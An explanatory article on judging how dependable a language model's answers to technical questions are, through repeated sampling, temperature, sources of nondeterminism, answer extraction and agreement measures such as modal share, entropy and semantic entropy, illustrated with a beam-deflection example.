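# Judging a language model's reliability on technical questions by repeated sampling and rewording

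## A single answer as one sample from many possible answers

Repeated sampling means judging how dependable a large language model is by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Related methods change the wording of the question between attempts, or ask for a ranked list each time and compare the lists. All of these methods rely on the fact that language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most people judge a model from a single *run*, which is one complete answer to one prompt in a fresh conversation.

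### Tokens, scores and a random draw

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

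*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates sampling with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their total, 19.125. The four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The computer then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the first token, a number from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects the second, and so on. More than a third of draws therefore select a token other than the most probable one.

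*Temperature* is a setting that changes the odds before the draw. The software divides every score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and only then applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature sharpens the probabilities and a high one flattens them. With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these values:

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
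|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Second | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability, a general property that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) sets out. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, identical prompts can produce different outputs because of the computing behind the model. Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy vocabulary at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 leaves the first two tokens, with their probabilities rescaled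 to 0.76 and 0.24.

Many users can no longer adjust these sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) lists an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar error from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. Google's documentation still has sample code that sets the temperature for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Where the company has fixed the temperature, the user gets an answer sampled at that setting and can learn about the odds of different answers only by asking again.

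### From token draws to an answer distribution

Someone who asks a model for a number cares little about the words that come before it, so the important quantity is how often the chain of draws ends in each number. A model's *answer distribution* is the probability of each possible final answer to a fixed prompt under fixed settings.

One question in structural engineering is how far the middle of a steel beam sags under a load. Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, rests on a support at each end, and carries 10 kilonewtons at its centre. Its elastic modulus E is 200 gigapascals, and the second moment of area I of its cross-section is 2,000 cm⁴. The textbook formula for load P and length L is $PL^3/48EI$, which gives 3.33 mm. The formula for a beam with rigidly clamped ends has 192 instead of 48, and gives 0.83 mm.

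Suppose that a model gives 3.33 mm in 60% of runs, 0.83 mm in 30%, and scattered other values in the remaining 10%. In 100 typical runs, it might reach 3.33 mm 25 times by recalling the right formula, 20 times by integrating the bending equation, and 15 times by an energy method. In another 30 runs it might use the formula for clamped ends, which gives 0.83 mm. In the last 10 it might make an arithmetic slip while using one of these methods, and get a different wrong value each time.

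The 60% is thus a sum over different routes to the same number. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the general form. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for a piece of reasoning and $y$ for a final answer; then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

To find the probability that the model answers y, one would multiply the probability of each text of reasoning it could produce by the probability that the text ends in y, then add up the products. Nobody can compute that sum in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only twenty tokens. The practical substitute is to run the model repeatedly and count the answers.

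The probability of each answer also changes during a run. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a separate answer distribution for each point in the reasoning, given the text so far. Before the beam model has produced anything, 3.33 mm has a 60% chance. Once the model has written the clamped formula, and if it never goes back to correct that formula, 3.33 mm has almost no chance and 0.83 mm has about a 90% chance. One draw, perhaps between the tokens "48" and "192", has nearly determined the answer, and the working that follows doesn't show how close the draw was.

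Lowering the temperature may therefore not produce the model's best answer. The correct value is the most common answer overall, but the most common single method is the clamped formula, which accounts for a third of all runs, including those with slips. If one token decides between the methods, greedy decoding uses the clamped formula and returns 0.83 mm every time. Even a temperature of 0.5 raises the clamped formula's share from 33% to 42%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the possible chains of reasoning as a branching graph with final answers at the tips, where a deterministic run follows one path and discards the rest, however much probability they hold.

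Some answer distributions are narrower than this one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, often concentrates the distribution on a single dominant answer. A model may therefore give the same answer nearly every time because of its post-training, and that answer may be wrong.

### What one answer and ten answers reveal

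A user who asks the beam question once has a 60% chance of getting 3.33 mm, but cannot work out that probability from the answer. A run that ends in 0.83 mm comes with a formula, units and correct arithmetic, just as a run that ends in 3.33 mm does. A single run shows that the model can produce a value, but not whether it does so in nearly every run or in one of twenty.

Two runs will agree about 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.3 × 0.3, ignoring the scattered values), so more than half the time a second run will show the user that the model has no settled answer.

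Ten runs will on average give 3.33 mm six times, 0.83 mm three times and a stray value once, though only about 11% of sets of ten split exactly this way. The correct value, 3.33 mm, appears more often than any other in about 81% of sets, ties with 0.83 mm in 8% and appears less often than 0.83 mm in 11%. All ten runs give 3.33 mm in fewer than one set in a hundred, so the user almost certainly learns that the answer varies, and usually sees which value is the main rival. An engineer can notice that 3.33 is four times 0.83, which suggests that the runs used the factors 48 and 192 and so differed on whether the ends are clamped. The user also gets a rough estimate of how common each answer is. Six out of ten is the most likely count for 3.33 mm when its true share is 60%, and comes up 25% of the time, but it also comes up about 15% of the time when the true share is 45% or 75%.

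Ten runs do not show that 3.33 mm is right. If a second model gave 0.83 mm in 60% of runs and 3.33 mm in 30%, its ten answers would show the same pattern of one frequent answer, one less frequent answer and one stray. A user with no other source of knowledge would have the same justification for choosing the wrong value. When two runs match, the chance that their answer is right rises from 60% to 80% for the first model but falls from 30% to 20% for the second. Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the model tends to be right on questions of this kind, or if its errors tend to scatter.

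### What counts as a technical question

A *technical question* is one with a checkable answer, such as a calculation, a science or medical exam question, a programming task or a data analysis. For example, a beam has one deflection under a given load, and anyone with the formula or a test rig can check it.

A checkable answer lets an examiner mark each run right or wrong and lets a user decide, before any marking, whether two runs gave the same answer. "3.33 mm", "0.00333 m" and "roughly 3.3 millimetres" are the same answer written as different strings of tokens. To count them together, someone has to fix a standard form, such as a unit and a tolerance for a number or a letter for a multiple-choice question. Two programs may behave alike but share hardly a line, so the natural comparison is whether they pass the same tests. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that methods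 that pool many runs work best when answers are short, discrete and easy to put into a standard form.

There is no comparably clear test for whether two essays on the causes of a war, or two designs for a bridge, give the same answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* also points out that many practical questions have several good answers, in which case variation between runs may be useful. A doctor who asks for the possible causes of a fever, for example, wants a list. When a technical question has one right answer, two runs that disagree cannot both be right, so disagreement reveals at least one error even when nobody knows the answer yet.

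### Correct, repeatable, stable and confident

Measurement specialists have long distinguished accuracy from repeatability. NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines accuracy as the closeness of a measurement to the value of the thing measured. Repeatability is the closeness of successive measurements to one another when they are made within a short time using the same procedure, observer, instrument and place. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is highly repeatable but inaccurate. The two are easy to confuse. The international vocabulary of measurement includes a note in its entry for precision, JCGM's *measurement precision*, that people sometimes wrongly use the word to mean accuracy.

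Four properties of a language model's answers need the same care.

*Correctness* is whether a single answer matches the true value. *Repeatability* is how closely answers agree when a user runs the identical prompt again under the same settings. *Stability under rewording* is how little the distribution of answers changes when the question's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. Its opposite is *prompt sensitivity*. NIST's nearest term is reproducibility, which means agreement under changed conditions, and NIST says a valid statement of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed. The same rule suits prompts, since an answer may stay the same when the word order changes but not when the units change.

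*Stated confidence* is the figure or phrase a model produces when a user asks how sure it is. The literature also uses "confidence" for other things. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) collects stated confidence with a follow-up question and records the probability of the answer's token separately. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) computes confidence from the spread of answers over repeated runs, which makes it a measure of repeatability. A reader told that a model was "90% confident" needs to know which of these is meant.

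The beam question shows how one of the properties can be present without another. The cases in the table are invented. The figure of 2.08 mm results from treating the load as if it were spread evenly along the beam.

| What happens | Correct | Repeatable | Stable under rewording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first run gives 3.33 mm; further runs scatter, and scatter differently after rewording | Yes | No | No | 90% |
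| Every run gives 0.83 mm; after rewording, every run gives 2.08 mm | No | Yes | No | 95% |
| Half the runs give 0.83 mm and half 2.08 mm, whatever the wording | No | No | Yes | 60% |
| Every run gives 0.83 mm, whatever the wording | No | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Every run gives 3.33 mm, whatever the wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60% |

Each of the first three cases has one of the properties and lacks the other two. The third can occur when a model gives the same two wrong answers in the same proportion however a user phrases the question. Stated confidence does not follow the pattern of any other column, and nothing in the way a model produces text ensures that it will.

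The last two cases are troublesome because they differ only in the value and in the model's stated confidence, which here is higher for the wrong answer. NIST defines random error as the part of an error that differs from one measurement to the next, and systematic error as the part that would remain in the average of infinitely many repetitions. It makes no sense to average answers such as 3.33 mm and 0.83 mm, so for a model the closest equivalent to the average is the most common answer, and the closest equivalent to a systematic error is a wrong value that recurs across runs. More runs will expose random error but leave systematic error unchanged.

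A user can observe the repeatability, stability and stated confidence of a model's answers by running it a few more times. The user wants to know whether an answer is correct, but someone who could already check that would seldom need to ask. The user therefore needs to know how strongly agreement among the answers indicates that the shared answer is correct.

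## Why the same prompt gives different answers

The value of agreement between repeated answers depends on what could vary between the runs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same question ten times, and the app adds the first answer to the prompt for the other nine. The ten answers will probably match, but they provide little more evidence than one answer would. If instead the company replaces the model after the fifth answer, the ten may disagree even if each model never changes its answer.

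### The random draw

The random choice of tokens usually causes the most variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same prompts at two temperatures. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

A few uncertain tokens are enough to make two runs differ. Suppose a worked solution has only 20 places where the next token is uncertain, and at each of them the most likely token has a 90% chance and one alternative has 10%. Two runs pick the same token at any one of these places 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but at all 20 places less than 2% of the time. Most of the differences are harmless, such as "so" instead of "therefore", but a difference can also change the method, as with the factors 48 and 192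 in the beam example.

In some subjects, the answer depends on a choice made early. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, put 60 graduate microeconomics problems to 38 models, five times each. Such problems start with a judgment that has few possible outcomes, such as whether a budget constraint binds, and all the algebra depends on it. A run that gets this judgment wrong can do the algebra correctly and still end with a wrong number. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, 62% of final answers to the unaltered problems were correct, but in 86% of responses the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. So at least 24% of responses had a wrong answer that followed from the reasoning, and these make up over 60% of all wrong answers. The grades don't show how early each mistake came, but they do show that consistent reasoning is weak evidence that a run started correctly.

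### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

With greedy decoding, the same prompt ought to produce the same text. It often does not, because computers round.

A computer stores a number with a limited count of digits and rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 has no effect either. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers with a true sum of zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

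A token's score comes from many such sums, so changing the order of addition can shift it slightly, which matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model answering the same question on two computer set-ups. On one, the most likely next word was "know", at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word on each set-up, and the two texts diverged from there.

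Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that it comes from the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models. GPUs do thousands of calculations side by side, and if they added the partial results in order of arrival, chance would decide the order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the main cause. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data returns exactly the same result each time, and the programs that run a language model hardly ever add numbers in order of arrival.

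The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. To save time, the server processes prompts from many users together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. Someone who knew every request in the batch could predict the server's result, but a single user doesn't know the other requests, so the variation looks random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation.

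Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. At temperature 0, the lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

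The fix was to rewrite the programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. One step, for example, used to split a list of 1,000 numbers into however many equal parts would keep the cores busy, and now splits it into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new programs, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the programs are slower. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new programs and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, its software for running models. Only whoever runs the server can switch it on, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero.

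Yuan and colleagues tried greater numerical precision instead. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Two of the four were *reasoning models*, which write out long working before the answer. When one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, more than 90% of its responses diverged between set-ups in the common 16-bit number format BF16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. Full 32-bit computation doubles the memory and time needed, so they also built a hybrid that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4%.

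Although the texts diverged, the same model's accuracy on MATH500 in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 set-ups, so most changes either left the final answers unchanged or cancelled out. On AIME'24, a competition paper with 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or nearly three problems. A non-reasoning model of the same size varied by less than 2 points on the same test. Reasoning models produce far more text, and in these tests their two most likely next tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

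Rounding also affects ordinary sampling because it changes the token probabilities before the model samples from them. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the change is significant for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this variation reaches the final answer. The study tested five models, all now old, on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. It ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence.

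They defined two *total agreement rates*. TARr@N is the percentage of questions on which all N runs produce the same raw text, character for character. TARa@N is the percentage on which all N runs give the same answer once a program has extracted it, so that "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". For Q questions, where $a_{q,i}$ is the answer to question q in run i,

$$\text{TARa@}N = \frac{100}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{q,1} = a_{q,2} = \dots = a_{q,N}\right]$$

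The bracket counts 1 if all the answers match and 0 if even one differs. Neither rate considers whether the answer is right.

On logic puzzles about the order of three objects, GPT-4o gave the same answer ten times on 99.6% of questions but the same text on only 36.8%. College mathematics went much worse. These are the results for its 100 questions, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten | Right in all ten | Right at least once |
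|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 89% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 25% | 22% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 22% | 4% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 7% | 3% | 75% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most repeatable model. It gave the same answer every time to 89 questions, but 55 of those answers were wrong and 34 right. GPT-4o did so for only 50 questions, but 44 of its answers were right. The last column overstates how well the unstable models did, because ten blind guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

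Across all the tasks, longer outputs tended to have lower agreement on both the text and the answer. The rounding explanation predicts this, because every extra token is another chance of a near-tie. But this is only a correlation, and harder tasks may produce answers that are both longer and less consistent. Akimitsu's experiment is a more direct test. Adding a request for an explanation raised the share of responses that contained one from 58% to 93% and raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on how often the final answer changed between runs.

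Atil and colleagues suggest limiting output length to make answers steadier, but this is risky with reasoning models. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit an 8,000-token limit on three of six calls and stopped before finishing its answer.

Atil and colleagues guessed that shared batches caused the variation, but they could not confirm this without access to the commercial servers. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without any of the usual speed optimisations, its output was fully repeatable. This fits the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab gave a year later.

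The scores in the table are out of date, but newer models still give unstable answers. Akimitsu also set the temperature to zero, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, still changed its final answer on about one question version in five. Some of the other models never received the setting. OpenAI's reasoning models reject it, but Akimitsu reached them through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, and OpenRouter drops the setting without an error message. When Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request with a temperature of 1.5, it went through as normal. A tester who doesn't know the setting was dropped may mistake ordinary sampling variation for rounding noise.

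### What reaches the model besides the question

A chatbot app sends the model more than the user types. It may add the company's hidden instructions, the user's custom instructions, notes saved from earlier chats (usually called *memory*) and the earlier messages in the conversation. The model computes its answer from all of this text, so two people who type the same words may be sending different prompts.

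A new conversation starts without the earlier messages, but custom instructions and memory remain. An engineer who once mentioned that their beams are built into walls might therefore get the formula for clamped ends in every later chat.

Memory is especially harmful to a repeated test because the runs are no longer independent. In the beam example, where the model is right in 60% of runs, ten independent runs almost never all agree. If the app saves the first answer and the model copies it, all ten runs always agree, and in 40% of sets they agree on a wrong answer. The tester learns nothing from the nine runs after the first. Repeating the question within one conversation causes the same problem.

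Calls through a company's programming interface (API) can avoid this. Akimitsu sent each question as a single message with no other instructions, to a service that kept nothing from one call to the next. But such calls leave out much of what the public app adds, so their results may not hold for someone who uses the app.

The answer can also depend on which company hosts the model. OpenRouter spreads calls for an open model across several hosting companies, which set different limits on response length. One host of DeepSeek R1 cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, so the same hard problem could get a complete or a truncated answer depending on the host. Akimitsu excluded the hosts with low limits and reran any response that was still cut off.

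When a chatbot searches the web, its answers can change during a test because the material online changes. In a 2026 trial, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims, published its own fact checks, and asked again. Grok first attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, Grok stopped attributing the remark to him but denied that he was mayor. One Gemini model used a fact check to correct its answer about AI-generated pictures of the Earth, while two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information.

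### Changes from one day to the next

Companies also change their models after release, sometimes without saying so. To detect such changes, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) created *GardenBench*, a cheap test of just over a hundred questions, from ciphers and logic puzzles to photographs of birds. They ran it on 16 models at the same hour each night, though they tested the most expensive models less often. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the scores changed enough to alter the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August.

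That does not show that either model had changed. GardenBench has only one run a day, so any real change is mixed up with the ordinary variation between runs. The two models averaged 73% and 72%. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right. The model that is truly one point better would then score lower on about a third of days, even without any updates.

The biggest swings came from two DeepSeek models that cannot process images and so took only four of the 11 groups of questions. One answer in the smallest group, which has five questions, changes their average by 5 points, compared with about 2 points for a model that took all 11 groups. The marking also adds noise, because a correct answer with extra words counts as wrong.

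In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The dip may reflect that change, but a slight difference between two single runs is weak evidence. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite a much larger shift. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June.

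Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* takes the same approach to public information. Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate throughout, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded, so a failure could come from random sampling, a search result, a model update or the phrasing.

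### What to hold fixed and what to let vary

To measure a model's answer distribution, a tester should keep everything the same except the random sampling and the server's load, which few users can control. If the goal is to predict how a chatbot will perform for its users over the next month, the tester should leave search on and spread the runs over many days, because those users will encounter the same changes. Even in that test, answers from earlier runs need to be kept out of the app's memory.

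| What the tester wants to know | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| How one model's answers to a prompt are distributed | Wording, settings and model version, with memory and search off and all runs close together in time | The draw and the server's load |
| What users of an app will get over a month | Wording and account settings, with no memory of earlier runs | The draw, search results, updates and the day |
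| Whether a company has changed its model | Everything in the first row, with several runs on each day | The draw and the day |
| Which of two models does better | Questions and day | The draw and the model |
| Whether a computation repeats exactly | Hardware, number format and order of addition, at temperature 0 | Only the server's load |

The third row needs several runs a day because the spread within a day shows how much answers vary when nothing has changed. A difference between days is evidence of an update only if it is clearly larger than that spread.

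Engineers who need to trace a fault like a computation to be exactly repeatable, but this is a bad way to judge how dependable an answer is, because the set-up makes the repeated answers agree.

To limit the effect of causes of variation that a tester cannot remove, *Belief-State Engine* compared methods on the same day, used a fixed model version where the company offered one, and repeated the experiments on an open model. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made 200 calls to each of five services within about three minutes on 1 September 2026, each in a fresh context, and recorded the model name returned with each response. It lists the default sampling settings as unknown, because the companies do not disclose them.

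## Measuring agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement among ten runs, a tester has to extract the final answer from each output, put the answers into a standard form, group those that are the same, and compute a score from the group sizes. A mistake in any of the first three steps can change the score, even if the model gave the same answer every time.

### From ten texts to ten answers

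A common way to extract the answer is to tell the model to end with a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:", and to search for that phrase with a program. If the phrase is missing, the program in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) looks for other clues, such as a boxed formula, a number or a concluding sentence. These fallback rules are riskier because, as *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) points out, a search without a fixed phrase can pick up a number from the response that was never the model's answer.

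Suppose ten runs of the beam question all reach the correct answer, 3.33 mm, and a simple program takes the last number after "Answer:".

| Runs | How the response ends | What the program extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Answer: 3.33 mm | 3.33 |
| 1 | Answer: 3.33 mm (0.00333 m) | 0.00333 |
| 1 | Answer: 3,33 mm | 333 |
| 1 | Answer: 10/3 mm | 3 |
| 1 | Answer: 3.33 mm, below the limit of 11.1 mm | 11.1 |

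The program counts five different answers where there is only one, so the model looks inconsistent when it isn't. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found similar mistakes in a public script for a multilingual mathematics test. The script takes the last number after a set phrase and treats a full stop as the decimal mark, which is wrong for French and German. If the phrase is missing, the script returns a blank. If that happened on every run of a repeated test, the blanks would match and the script would report perfect agreement.

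A program that compares answers works better if it converts metres to millimetres, handles decimal commas and works out fractions. *Probing Memes in LLMs* uses two software tools, Math-Verify and SymPy, to compare answers as mathematical expressions instead of strings of characters.

A tolerance can match answers that differ by rounding, but the groups can then depend on which answer the program reads first. With a tolerance of 1%, 3.30 matches 3.33 and 3.33 matches 3.36, but 3.30 doesn't match 3.36. Rounding every answer to two significant figures avoids this problem but puts 3.349 and 3.351 in different groups. Neither rule is perfect, so the tester should choose one before seeing the answers.

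Extraction failures can be common enough to outweigh everything else. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests and asked them to finish with "Final answer:". On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B didn't follow this format in over 60% of its responses. Its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower when measured by pattern matching than by a language-model judge, whose verdicts matched those of human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 24 points, almost entirely because the extracted text didn't match the reference answer exactly, and the model fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36. These were single runs, but the same faults would distort a repeated test. If each of ten correct responses had a 60% chance of failing extraction, the most common extracted result would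 usually be a blank.

Even a program that rarely fails to extract answers can make a model look inconsistent when the test is strict. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which extraction succeeded 98.7% of the time. At that rate, if failures occur at random, about 12% of questions will have at least one extraction failure in ten runs. A measure that requires ten identical answers, such as the total agreement rate of Atil and colleagues, would then mark those questions as unstable even if the model gave the same answer every time.

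*More Accurate or More Efficient?* records extraction failures separately from wrong answers, though it counts both as wrong in its accuracy figures. A tester measuring agreement can also record failures separately, computing the score from the extracted answers and reporting the number of failures alongside it. Dropping the failures would hide signs of instability. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, nearly half of the extraction failures came from responses that gave several contradictory answers.

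### Three scores from the same counts

Suppose the ten extracted answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1.

The *modal share* is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, here 7/10 or 0.70. Several papers call it self-consistency. It is easy to understand, but it does not show how the other three answers are distributed.

*Entropy* takes account of every group. If $p_c$ is the fraction of runs in group $c$, the entropy is

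$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The three groups contribute 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to an entropy of about 1.16 bits. Entropy is 0 when all the runs agree and rises as the answers spread out. Two equally common answers give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally common answers, about 2.2 here.

*Pairwise agreement* is the fraction of pairs of runs that match. Ten runs form 45 pairs. The group of seven contains 21 matching pairs, the group of two contains one and the single answer none, so the score is 22/45, or about 0.49. For $n$ runs with $n_c$ in group $c$,

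$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Other ways of splitting ten runs show where the scores differ.

| Sizes of the groups | Modal share | Entropy in bits | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The ranking of the last two rows depends on the score. The even split between two answers shows more agreement by entropy, because there are only two candidates, but less by modal share and pairwise agreement, because neither candidate leads. An engineer who wants to know how many possibilities to check would use entropy, while someone who plans to adopt the most common answer would use modal share.

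With few runs, the modal share tends to come out too high and the entropy too low, because rare answers often don't turn up. If a model has ten equally likely answers, its true entropy is 3.32 bits, but ten runs give that figure only if all ten answers differ, which happens less than once in 2,000 tries. Pairwise agreement has no such bias, since on average it equals the true chance that two runs match, even with only two runs.

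### The floor that guessing sets

On a multiple-choice question, runs sometimes agree even when the model picks at random. With four options, two random picks match 25% of the time. The modal share of ten random picks averages about 0.42, and it can't fall below 0.30 because at least three of the ten must land on the same option. A modal share of 0.42 on a four-option test is therefore no evidence of knowledge. On the beam question, where the model could name any number, the same share would show a clear preference for one value.

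One correction rescales pairwise agreement so that guessing among $k$ options scores 0 and full agreement scores 1:

$$A' = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

When ten answers to a four-option question split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, correcting for chance lowers the agreement score from 0.49 to 0.32. The correction assumes that a guessing model picks all the options equally often. If the model instead chooses B in 70% of runs when guessing, two runs will match about half the time, and the corrected score will still look like a sign of partial knowledge.

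### Answers that are numbers

Grouping answers ignores how far apart they are. If a model estimates the cost of a bridge as 10.1, 10.4 and 9.8 million, the three answers are all different but close. The usual score for such cases is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For these three estimates it is 0.03, so they typically differ from their mean by about 3%.

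The coefficient of variation works badly when the answers come from different methods. Suppose ten answers to a beam question are 3.33 mm seven times, 0.83 mm twice and 2.08 mm once. Their mean is 2.7 mm, which no run gave and no formula produces, and the coefficient of variation is 0.39. The coefficient doesn't show that seven runs agreed exactly.

A single error can also dominate the coefficient of variation. If nine runs give 3.33 and one gives 3,330 because of a unit error, the coefficient exceeds 3, though the modal share is 0.90. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. Answers of 20, 21 and 22 degrees Celsius have a coefficient of 0.048, but the same temperatures in kelvins have one of 0.003. For quantities that can be negative, the mean may be close to zero, which makes the coefficient very large. The coefficient therefore suits positive quantities with a true zero,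 such as lengths and costs, and only after the tester has checked whether the individual answers form separate clusters.

### Grouping free text by meaning

Many technical answers are sentences, such as a diagnosis or the cause of a fault, and no conversion of units will show whether two sentences match. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures the spread of meanings instead of the spread of texts. It has three steps:

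1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

The second step uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model needs the question as context, because "Paris" implies nothing on its own but means "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

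In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two because they mean the same thing gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Both figures use natural logarithms; in bits they are 1.36 and 0.47.

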